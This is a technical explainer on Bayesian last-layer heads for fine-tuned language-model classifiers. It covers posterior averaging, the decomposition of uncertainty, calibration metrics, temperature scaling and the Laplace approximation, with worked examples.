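# Bayesian output heads for fine-tuned language models: approximations, cost and calibration

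## What is a Bayesian output head?

A Bayesian output head is the final layer of a classifier, with a probability distribution over its weights instead of the single set that ordinary training produces. It averages the predictions of many sets of weights, counting each set more heavily the more plausible it is given the training data. The aim is for the classifier's probabilities to reflect more accurately how likely its answers are to be right, since ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce probabilities that are too high. People who use a language model to sort support tickets or medical notes need accurate probabilities to decide which answers to check.

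### The ordinary classifier

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Everything before the final classification layer is the backbone. Its output for a text $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. Encoder models such as BERT process a text in both directions and add a special classification token, whose vector represents the whole text. Decoder models, which most chatbots use, process a text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) therefore takes its features from the last token.

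The output head turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W\phi(x), \qquad p(c \mid x, W) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

$W$ has one row of $d$ weights for each class. Most heads also add a constant for each class, which the formula can include as the weight on an extra feature fixed at 1. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and the sigmoid function replaces the softmax. The head is much smaller than the backbone. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) classify comments into 28 emotions from 768 features, using a head with 21,532 parameters and an encoder with more than a hundred million.

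Training adjusts the head, and often the backbone too, to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the true label. This produces a point-estimate head, a single matrix $W$ that does not indicate how many other matrices would have fit the training data equally well.

### Why one set of weights can be overconfident

Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a small set of school science questions. With ordinary training, the model answered 81.05% of the test questions correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 17.95%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99%. Pre-trained models are reasonably well calibrated before fine-tuning. Yang, Robeyns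 and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, suggest that calibration gets worse because fine-tuning usually uses little data.

Part of the mechanism is that once a head classifies every training text correctly, larger weights still lower the training loss. Doubling all the weights doubles every logit, which changes no decision but moves the probability of each correct label closer to 1. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights until a penalty on their size or early stopping stops this. With a few hundred texts and a thousand features, a head that separates the training set perfectly almost always exists.

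In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, for example, Khan and Misri (2026) tuned ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million weights, on 143 labelled rows. When they increased the number of passes over those rows from 4 to 54, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, which could be due to chance, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. They ran each setting once, on synthetic labels, and tuned the whole network under a two-layer head, so the final layer may not be the only cause of the rise in ECE.

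The other part of the mechanism is that few examples leave most of the head undetermined. With 143 training texts and 1,024 fixed features, the feature vectors span at most 143 directions, so a row of weights can move in at least 881 directions without changing any training logit. Heads that differ only along those directions fit the training set equally well but can give different probabilities for a new text. The probability from a point-estimate head does not reflect this variation.

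### Prior, posterior and predictive

Bayesian inference keeps all of these heads and weights them. It starts from a prior $p(W)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any labels. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, use a Gaussian, as do Xiang and colleagues, who centre theirs on zero, so that small weights start out more plausible than large ones. The likelihood $p(D \mid W)$ is the probability that a given head assigns to all the training labels $D$ together. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

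$$p(W \mid D) \propto p(D \mid W)\, p(W)$$

Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights looks for the peak of this distribution, which is why papers call the point-estimate head MAP, for maximum a posteriori. The Bayesian head uses the rest of the distribution as well. Its output is the posterior predictive, the class probabilities averaged over every head in proportion to its posterior probability:

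$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, describe the same operation as model averaging.

As a toy example, suppose a film review classifier has only two features, one that responds to words of praise and one that responds to irony. (Real features are harder to interpret.) If the training set contains no ironic reviews, the second feature is always zero during training. The labels then fix the first weight at about 2 but don't constrain the second. The three heads below fit the training data equally well, and each is shown with the probability it gives to "positive".

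| Head weights | Plain praise, features (1.5, 0) | Ironic praise, features (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 95% | 88% |
| (2, 3) | 95% | 99% |
| (2, −3) | 95% | 27% |
| Average of the three | 95% | 71% |

Ordinary training with a weight penalty would choose the head (2, 0) and give the ironic review 88%. Averaging the three heads' probabilities gives 71%, because one head counts irony as evidence of a bad review. On plain praise the heads agree, so averaging changes nothing. The heads have equal shares here to keep the sums simple, though a Gaussian prior would somewhat favour (2, 0). The probability drops to 71% only if each head's logit goes through the sigmoid before the averaging, since averaging the weights first gives (2, 0) and 88% again.

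The confidence of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the individual heads. Averaging can therefore correct overconfidence but not underconfidence, and not every fine-tuned model is overconfident. When Khan and Misri replaced about a fifth of their training labels with random wrong ones, average confidence fell 12.3 points below accuracy. Averaging over heads would probably make a model like that more underconfident.

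### Noisy labels and uncertain weights

A probability of 71% can arise for two reasons. The review may be ambiguous, so that careful readers would disagree about it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data will not remove it. Or the review may be clear enough, but the training set contained too little data to determine the weights, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and counts an unreliable annotator separately, as measurement noise. A head trained on the resulting labels cannot separate this noise from aleatoric uncertainty.

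A point-estimate head can represent aleatoric uncertainty. If seven in ten reviews with certain features are labelled "positive", then 70% is the right probability for that label. But Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) point out in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that this output doesn't reflect how much data supports it. The head gives the same 70% whether seven out of ten reviews were positive or seven thousand out of ten thousand.

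With several heads the two parts come apart. Write $H$ for entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for an even split between two classes. The standard decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\big[\text{average prediction}\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H\big[\text{each head's prediction}\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

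and the remainder measures how far the heads disagree. For the ironic review the total is 0.86 bits, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.39 epistemic. For plain praise the total is 0.28 bits, all of it aleatoric. A single head has an epistemic part of exactly zero by construction, whatever text it receives.

Inoshita and Ueno applied this decomposition to Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled for emotion. They kept RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, fixed and drew 30 samples of the head's weights. When they trained the head on the annotators' full vote shares, the aleatoric part correlated more strongly with disagreement about each emotion than a single head's entropy did (rank correlation 0.49 versus 0.21). However, the sampled head had a worse ECE against the majority label, at 0.193 compared with 0.085 for the single head. They attributed this to the metric, which penalises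 a model for spreading probability over several emotions even when the annotators' votes were similarly spread.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that with finite data the entropy terms only estimate the irreducible and reducible parts of the uncertainty, and can estimate them badly. More data also does not always reduce the epistemic part, although many textbook definitions say it does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a case similar to the film reviews. All training examples come from one region, and the label in a second region depends on a hidden coin flip. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the flip, but a single example from the second region reveals the result. Similarly, a million more sincere reviews would not change the irony weight.

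A Bayesian head can represent both kinds of uncertainty, but it captures only part of the epistemic kind because its distribution covers the head's weights and takes the features as given. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation of last-layer methods in general. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a linear Bayesian head can represent uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the learned features. If the backbone mapped ironic and sincere praise to the same feature vector, every head would give both the same output, and the epistemic term would not reflect the problem.

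### Why the average needs an approximation

For regression with Gaussian noise and fixed features, the posterior and the predictive both have exact formulas. Harrison and colleagues note that neither has one when the output is a softmax. Normalising the product of prior and likelihood then requires integrating over every weight in the head, which is more than 21,000 dimensions for the 28-emotion classifier. Practical methods replace the posterior with something simpler: a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, a Gaussian fitted by optimisation, or a finite collection of sampled or separately trained heads.

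If the posterior over the weights for class $c$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$, then the logit for a text $x$ is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_c^\top \phi(x)$ and variance $\phi(x)^\top S_c\, \phi(x)$. This variance is large when the features point in directions where the training data only weakly constrain the weights. Across the three heads in the film example, the variance is 0 for plain praise and 6 for the ironic review.

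The last step, averaging the softmax over Gaussian logits, has no analytic solution. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) starts from this problem. The usual workaround is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws $K$ heads from the approximate posterior, computes the class probabilities under each, and takes the mean. The backbone runs only once per text because every draw uses the same features. Mucsányi and colleagues find sampling more troublesome when there are many classes, since the computation needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of classes. They replace the softmax with functions whose Gaussian averages have a closed or nearly closed form.

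### Three setups that share a name

Papers on "Bayesian last layers" for language models describe three different arrangements, and a result from one need not carry over to another.

In the simplest version, the backbone stays frozen and only the head is trained. Inoshita and Ueno do this, as do Harrison and colleagues in their one text experiment. That experiment trains heads on features from OPT-175B, a decoder with 175 billion weights, using between 10 and 25,000 film reviews. The features can also come from a backbone already fine-tuned on the same task. This version is more suspect because the backbone has by then learned to separate the training texts by class, so the head's posterior is fitted to examples that look easier than new ones will.

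Joint training fits the distribution over head weights while the backbone is still changing, so the features adapt to the uncertain head. Xiang and colleagues keep the original weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and train small added matrices, a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), together with the head's posterior. Any gain in calibration may come as much from better features as from averaging over head weights. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with an ordinary head whose backbone is trained in the same way.

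The remaining arrangement has no classification head. A generative model ends in a vocabulary layer, which gives a logit to every token the model could write next. Yang and colleagues ask Llama-2-7B a question and read the logits for "True" and "False", or for the letters A to D. That layer has about 131 million weights (4,096 features times 32,000 tokens), whereas a four-class head on the same features would have 16,384. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) replaces the vocabulary layer with a single vector of $d$ weights that scores each candidate answer in turn.

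There is little reason to prefer a classification head to a written answer for accuracy. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two on patent texts and found no significant difference on either of their datasets. The choice matters more for a Bayesian treatment, because it determines which weights "last layer" refers to. In the last-layer version of the method that Yang and colleagues tested, the posterior covers only the LoRA matrices attached to the vocabulary layer, and the 131 million weights underneath stay fixed.

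## How is calibration measured, and what does temperature scaling already fix?

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the texts that it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class, which is the largest of the class probabilities. *SupportCal* (2026) gives the formal condition, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the true one:

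$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = \gamma) = \gamma \quad \text{for every } \gamma$$

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a model is calibrated. Every measure of calibration therefore averages over many predictions, which loses some information.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width. They then take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

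$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Take a two-class classifier that makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at 0.95 confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and it makes the other 40 at 0.70 and gets 28 right (70%). The first bin is off by ten points and the second is exactly right:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.70 - 0.70| = 0.06$$

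This number does not show whether the confidence is too high or too low. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the absolute value, which gives a signed ECE of −0.06 here. A negative value means the classifier is mostly overconfident. The choice of bins does not affect signed ECE, because the sum reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence (79% minus 85%).

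The drawback of signed ECE is that errors of opposite sign cancel. If the classifier had got 34 of the 40 less confident predictions right, it would be underconfident by 15 points in that bin, and signed ECE would be exactly 0 while ECE rose to 0.12. Seligmann and colleagues found that this is rarely a problem in practice, because most of their models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. They still report both ECE and signed ECE.

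Ordinary ECE has the same problem inside each bin. If one wide bin held all 100 predictions in the altered example, ECE would also be 0. Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer predictions, so their accuracy differs from their confidence partly by chance, and taking the absolute value turns that noise into a higher ECE. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) tested an average of three fine-tuned encoders on 22,380 posts and measured an ECE of 0.0063 with 10 bins and 0.0076 with 30. With only a few hundred texts, the choice of bins would probably matter more. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins therefore mean little.

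Some variants of ECE change the bins or how their errors are combined. Maximum calibration error, for instance, uses only the bin with the largest error. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and found an ECE of 0.072 but a maximum calibration error of 0.539. A bin with very few predictions can produce a maximum that large.

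A more basic weakness of ECE is that a useless classifier can score well on it. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if the probability it gives every input is the overall rate of the positive class. If 79% of film reviews are positive, answering "positive, 79%" for every review gives an ECE near zero.

### Scores that also reward accuracy

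Two other measures do not have this weakness. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy from training, computed on test texts. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, where $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_c (p_{ic} - y_{ic})^2$$

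Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For the Brier score with two classes, a line of algebra shows this. Suppose a classifier gives a group of texts the probability $p$ of being positive, and a share $q$ of them really are. Their average score is then

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2 = 2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero only when $p = q$. The second shrinks as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so it is smaller when a classifier sorts the texts into groups that each consist almost entirely of one class. In the worked example, the Brier score is 0.333, and miscalibration accounts for only 0.012 of it. The table compares that classifier with three others that have an ECE of zero.

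| Classifier | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 60 texts at 0.95, 40 at 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.540 | 0.333 |
| Same answers, with 0.95 corrected to 0.85 | 0 | 0.498 | 0.321 |
| Base rate: 0.79 for every text | 0 | 0.514 | 0.332 |
| Coin flip: 0.50 for every text, half of them right | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

The corrected classifier has the best NLL and Brier score and the coin flip has the worst, but their ECE is the same. The base-rate classifier has a better NLL than the overconfident one. Nine wrong answers given with 0.95 confidence account for half of the overconfident classifier's total NLL. NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it, whereas each text adds at most 2 to the sum used to compute the Brier score.

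Because both scores also reward accuracy, neither isolates calibration. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with decision models, which pick from a list of answers and return a probability for each. The encoders had clearly higher ECE on the datasets they were trained for, but the Brier scores did not differ significantly because the encoders were more accurate. ECE and the Brier score can also move in opposite directions. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, rescaling the logits improved the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but made ECE slightly worse. A claim that one head is better calibrated than another is therefore safer when ECE and at least one of the two scores agree.

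### Groups that an average hides

All of these measures can look acceptable on a whole test set even when the model is badly calibrated on part of it. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3 on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Its ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. They prompted the model rather than training a classification head, but a model with a trained head could show the same pattern.

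*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on whether to flag about 1,400 items as unsafe, and compared calibration on harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, most of which it flagged. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest overall ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

A gap between languages is miscalibration that a user could correct, because the user knows a text's language before classifying it. The true label is unknown at that point, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows gaps when results are split by true label. For example, the base-rate classifier above is always right on positive reviews and always wrong on negative ones. Hu's figures are therefore better evidence of which mistakes a model makes than of how far its confidence is off.

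### How overconfident fine-tuned classifiers are now

Recent measurements mostly come from small encoders. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions in social media posts, and found average ECEs of 0.129 and 0.134. Trojan and Gebala found that RoBERTa-large's ECE ranged from 0.035 on film review sentiment to 0.136 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Training with LoRA gave similar ECEs, lower on some tasks and higher on others.

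An ECE near 0.07 can be large for a classifier with a low error rate. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence stops at 100%. On the question-answering task, Trojan and Gebala's fully fine-tuned model was wrong on 7.4% of the test examples and had an ECE of 7.2%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 99.8%, so its probabilities gave almost no indication of which answers to check. With LoRA, accuracy was about the same and ECE was half as large.

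Of the five tasks with usable figures, the two with more than 60,000 training examples had lower ECE after full fine-tuning than the three with fewer than 10,000. This fits the idea that small training sets worsen overconfidence, although the tasks also differ in difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), which fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether two database entries describe the same thing, found no correlation between ECE and dataset size.

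Evidence about classification heads on larger models is more limited. Xiang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B classifier had an ECE of about 0.18, but on a small dataset. Hu also tested four dedicated moderation models, which developers had fine-tuned to answer with words such as "safe" or "unsafe". Their ECE averaged 0.13 on benchmarks without known overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Fine-tuning for the task was therefore associated with better calibration, but general-purpose chat models are a poor baseline because instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can itself harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction tuning raises accuracy but worsens both ECE and the Brier score. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with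 Label Smoothing*, saw the same loss of calibration across several open models.

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Desai and Durrett found in 2020 that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated. The newer RoBERTa figures suggest that calibration depends on the task and the training recipe.

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy adds a single number to the trained classifier. Cox used the same one-parameter model in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated, and Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks in 2017, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, recount. It works as follows:

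1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze it.
2. Run it on a set of labelled texts that it has not seen, and store the logits $z_i$ and the labels $y_i$.
3. Find the temperature $T > 0$ that minimises the NLL on those texts:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}$$

4. Divide the logits of every new text by $\hat{T}$ before applying the softmax.

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The temperature is easy to fit because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and, if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out texts, has a single minimum.

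Temperature scaling fails badly when the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out texts, because the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the scaled classifier becomes completely certain of every prediction. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 held-out texts. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 in such cases.

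Minimising the same loss a second time helps because temperature scaling fits one number, rather than millions of weights, to texts the model has not seen. This leaves little room for overfitting, but also little flexibility. In the worked example, the best temperature is about 1.6, which lowers the first group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.863 and the second's from 0.70 to 0.630. The first group is now nearly calibrated, but the second, which was calibrated before, has become underconfident. ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.036 and NLL from 0.540 to 0.503.

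On real classifiers the gains are often larger. Boulila and colleagues fine-tuned twelve encoders to sort Reddit posts by mental health topic. All twelve were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52, and after scaling each had an ECE below 0.011. The fitted temperatures for Hu's six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In the entity-matching study, scaling reduced ECE by only 8% to 24% on the public datasets, even though the temperature was chosen to minimise ECE.

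### Why a Bayesian head has to beat it

Temperature scaling takes seconds to fit, adds one division per prediction, and needs no change to training. A paper that compares a Bayesian head only with an unscaled point-estimate head doesn't show whether the gain comes from averaging over weights or just from lower confidence. For example, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Bayesian version of LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84%. Hu's figures amount to reductions of 64% to 83% from a single temperature. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't show which method is better, but they do show that temperature scaling could account for much of a reduction that large.

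A fair comparison gives both heads the same labelled data. Temperature scaling needs some texts kept out of training, which leaves noticeably fewer to train on when there are only 150 labelled texts in total. If a Bayesian head can do without these held-out texts, it should be trained on them too.

Temperature scaling is also limited on familiar texts, because with two classes it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence. If the least confident half goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer gets the same texts before and after scaling. In Hu's test, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B at any temperature. With more than two classes, the ranking can shift somewhat, because confidence then depends on all the logits. A Bayesian head can change the ranking in both cases, because it lowers confidence more for texts with high logit variance. This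 could help a reviewer find more of the mistakes if the variance is higher where the classifier is wrong.

### When the texts change

The temperature reflects how overconfident the classifier was on the held-out texts. On a different kind of text, accuracy usually falls, but the logits may not shrink to match. If they don't, the old temperature is too low. Piccolo and colleagues tested this by applying each of their two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, to emotion datasets it was not trained on. The table gives the average ECE of the two encoders.

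| Texts and temperature | tabularisai | XLM-EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, no scaling | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| Same dataset, scaled | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| New dataset, no scaling | 0.226 | 0.195 |
| New dataset, temperature from the original dataset | 0.120 | 0.101 |
| New dataset, temperature from the new dataset | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The old temperature still removed about half of the error, but left the encoders nearly as miscalibrated as they had been on familiar text without any scaling. The last row shows that a single number would have been enough, had it been the right one. Finding it took labelled texts from the new dataset. (Piccolo and colleagues had not stored predictions on separate validation texts, so they fitted each temperature on half of a test set and measured ECE on the other half.)

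Boulila and colleagues saw a similar change when they moved to another collection of Reddit posts. Four encoders that needed temperatures of 1.33 to 1.47 on the original posts needed 1.76 to 2.40 on the new ones. Fitting the temperatures on 892 labelled posts from the new collection reduced the encoders' ECE from 0.070–0.105 to 0.027–0.054.

Refitting the temperature is therefore an easy solution for anyone who can label several hundred texts from the new source. The case for a Bayesian head is stronger when those labels are unavailable, or when familiar and unfamiliar texts arrive mixed together, because a single temperature scales the logits of every text equally. A last-layer Laplace head in effect gives each text its own temperature, which rises with the logit variance. Whether that variance rises enough on unfamiliar text depends on the features that the last layer receives.

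## How does a Laplace approximation make a trained head Bayesian?

A Laplace approximation turns one trained head into a Gaussian distribution over heads. The trained weights are its mean, and the curvature of the training loss around them determines its spread. The more slowly the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the more values of that weight are plausible given the data, and the wider the Gaussian.

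The Laplace approximation dates from 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys its modern variants and introduces laplace, a software library that applies it to networks after training. The method leaves the trained weights unchanged. For a last layer, it needs only one more pass over the training texts, to collect their features and predicted probabilities.

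### From the training loss to a Gaussian

Put all the head's weights into one vector $w$. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the negative log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior variance, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to zero. $L$ is the ordinary training loss summed over the $N$ training texts, plus a penalty on squared weights. Most software averages the loss instead, so a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ there corresponds to $\lambda = N\eta$. Leaving out the factor $N$ makes the posterior much too wide.

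The approximation then takes three steps:

1. Train the head until $L$ reaches its minimum, at weights $\hat{w}$.
2. Expand the loss to second order around that point. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and there is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H\, (w-\hat{w})$$

3. Take the exponential of $-L(w)$, which is proportional to the posterior. With the expansion in place of $L$, the result is a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

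*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes last-layer Laplace as this Gaussian multiplied by a point mass on every earlier weight, which means the backbone's weights are treated as known exactly.

### The curvature of a softmax head

For a text with class probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_C)$, the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits form the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The logits are linear in the weights, so the chain rule only brings in the features:

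$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\text{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\big) \otimes \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \lambda I$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. With two classes and a single logit, the formula becomes simpler:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \lambda I$$

The true labels affect both formulas only through the trained weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a text to which the head assigns a probability of 50% and 0.0099 for one it classifies with 99% confidence, so one borderline text constrains the head as much as about 25 confident ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses the same factor to pick the test item that would most reduce the variance of its estimate. If the head assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 to every training text, the data contribute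 very little curvature, and the prior mostly determines the spread of the approximate posterior.

Suppose the film review classifier with weights (2, 0) was trained on 100 sincere reviews, each with a praise feature of 1.5 or −1.5. Every training logit is 3 or −3, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.045 and the data contribute a curvature of 100 × 0.045 × 1.5² ≈ 10.2 for the praise weight. The irony feature was always zero, so the data contribute no curvature for the irony weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance is therefore 1/11.2 ≈ 0.09 for the praise weight and 1 for the irony weight. The logit variance is then 0.20 for plain praise, with features (1.5, 0), and 1.09 for ironic praise, with features (1, 1).

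In a deep network the Hessian has an additional part, which comes from the logits bending as the weights change:

$$H_{\text{data}} = \sum_i J_i^\top \big(\text{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\big) J_i + \sum_i \sum_c (p_{ic} - y_{ic})\, \nabla^2 z_{ic}$$

$J_i$ holds the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The second sum can be negative in some directions, which would produce negative variances. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) avoids this by keeping only the first sum. For a linear head, $\nabla^2 z_{ic}$ is zero, so the GGN is the exact Hessian. The logits are also exactly Gaussian when the head's weights are, as Daxberger and colleagues point out, whereas a whole-network Laplace approximation has to assume Gaussian logits. Both facts hold only for the final linear layer, so in a two-layer head like Khan and Misri's, the first layer would count as part of the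 backbone.

### Full, Kronecker-factored and diagonal covariances

A full covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For the 28-emotion head with 21,532 parameters, that is about 464 million entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) needs about 592,000, because it replaces the sum of Kronecker products with a single product:

$$\sum_i \Lambda_i \otimes \phi_i\phi_i^\top \;\approx\; \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Lambda_i\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big), \qquad \Lambda_i = \text{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top$$

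The KFAC approximation would be exact if $\Lambda_i$ were the same for every text. It keeps the correlations between features and those between classes, but drops any link between a text's features and how confidently the head classifies it. Borderline texts therefore lose their extra influence along their own feature directions.

A common shortcut for adding the prior can cause a further error. It adds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the diagonal of each factor, which creates unwanted cross terms when the factors are multiplied. In a direction that no training text covers, the precision should be $\lambda$, but the shortcut gives $\lambda + g\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $g$ is the curvature of the class factor. The variance is therefore too small in the directions where the training data provides the least information. Daxberger and colleagues warn that the shortcut can be crude and cite a method by Immer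 and colleagues that adds the prior exactly, using the eigenvectors of the two factors.

A diagonal covariance keeps one variance per weight and drops all correlations between weights. Suppose two features were always equal in training, both 1 or both −1, the $p(1-p)$ terms sum to 10, and $\lambda$ is 1. The data then determine the sum of the two features' weights but not their difference.

| Features of the new text | Logit variance, full covariance | Logit variance, diagonal |
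|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1), never seen in training | 2.00 | 0.18 |

The diagonal version gives both texts the same variance, since each feature on its own looks familiar. Features in language models are usually correlated, so this problem is likely to arise in practice.

Daxberger and colleagues compared the three structures on a small image classifier, treating all its weights as uncertain. NLL was 0.302 with a diagonal covariance, 0.282 with KFAC and 0.285 with a full covariance. The full covariance was best at recognising unfamiliar images. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more uncertain than a random familiar one, was 87.6%, compared with 83.6% for KFAC and 83.2% for the diagonal.

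A full covariance is often practical for text classifiers with few classes. With a single logit, KFAC saves nothing, because the class factor is one number. Daxberger and colleagues used full covariances for both of their text datasets, which have two and five classes. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) also uses a full covariance, applying the laplace library to the last layer of two sleep-scoring networks.

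### From logit variance to a probability

With two classes, the logit for a new text is Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the ordinary trained logit, and variance $s^2 = \phi(x)^\top H^{-1} \phi(x)$. The posterior predictive is the average of the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ over this Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, but the probit approximation gives a close estimate by replacing the sigmoid with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

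The first step is to rescale $\Phi$ to $\Phi(kz)$, with $k$ chosen so that its slope at zero matches the sigmoid's. *MALIBO* (2023), a method for optimising expensive experiments, does this in its derivation. At zero, the sigmoid's slope is $1/4$ and that of $\Phi(kz)$ is $k/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $k^2 = \pi/8$.

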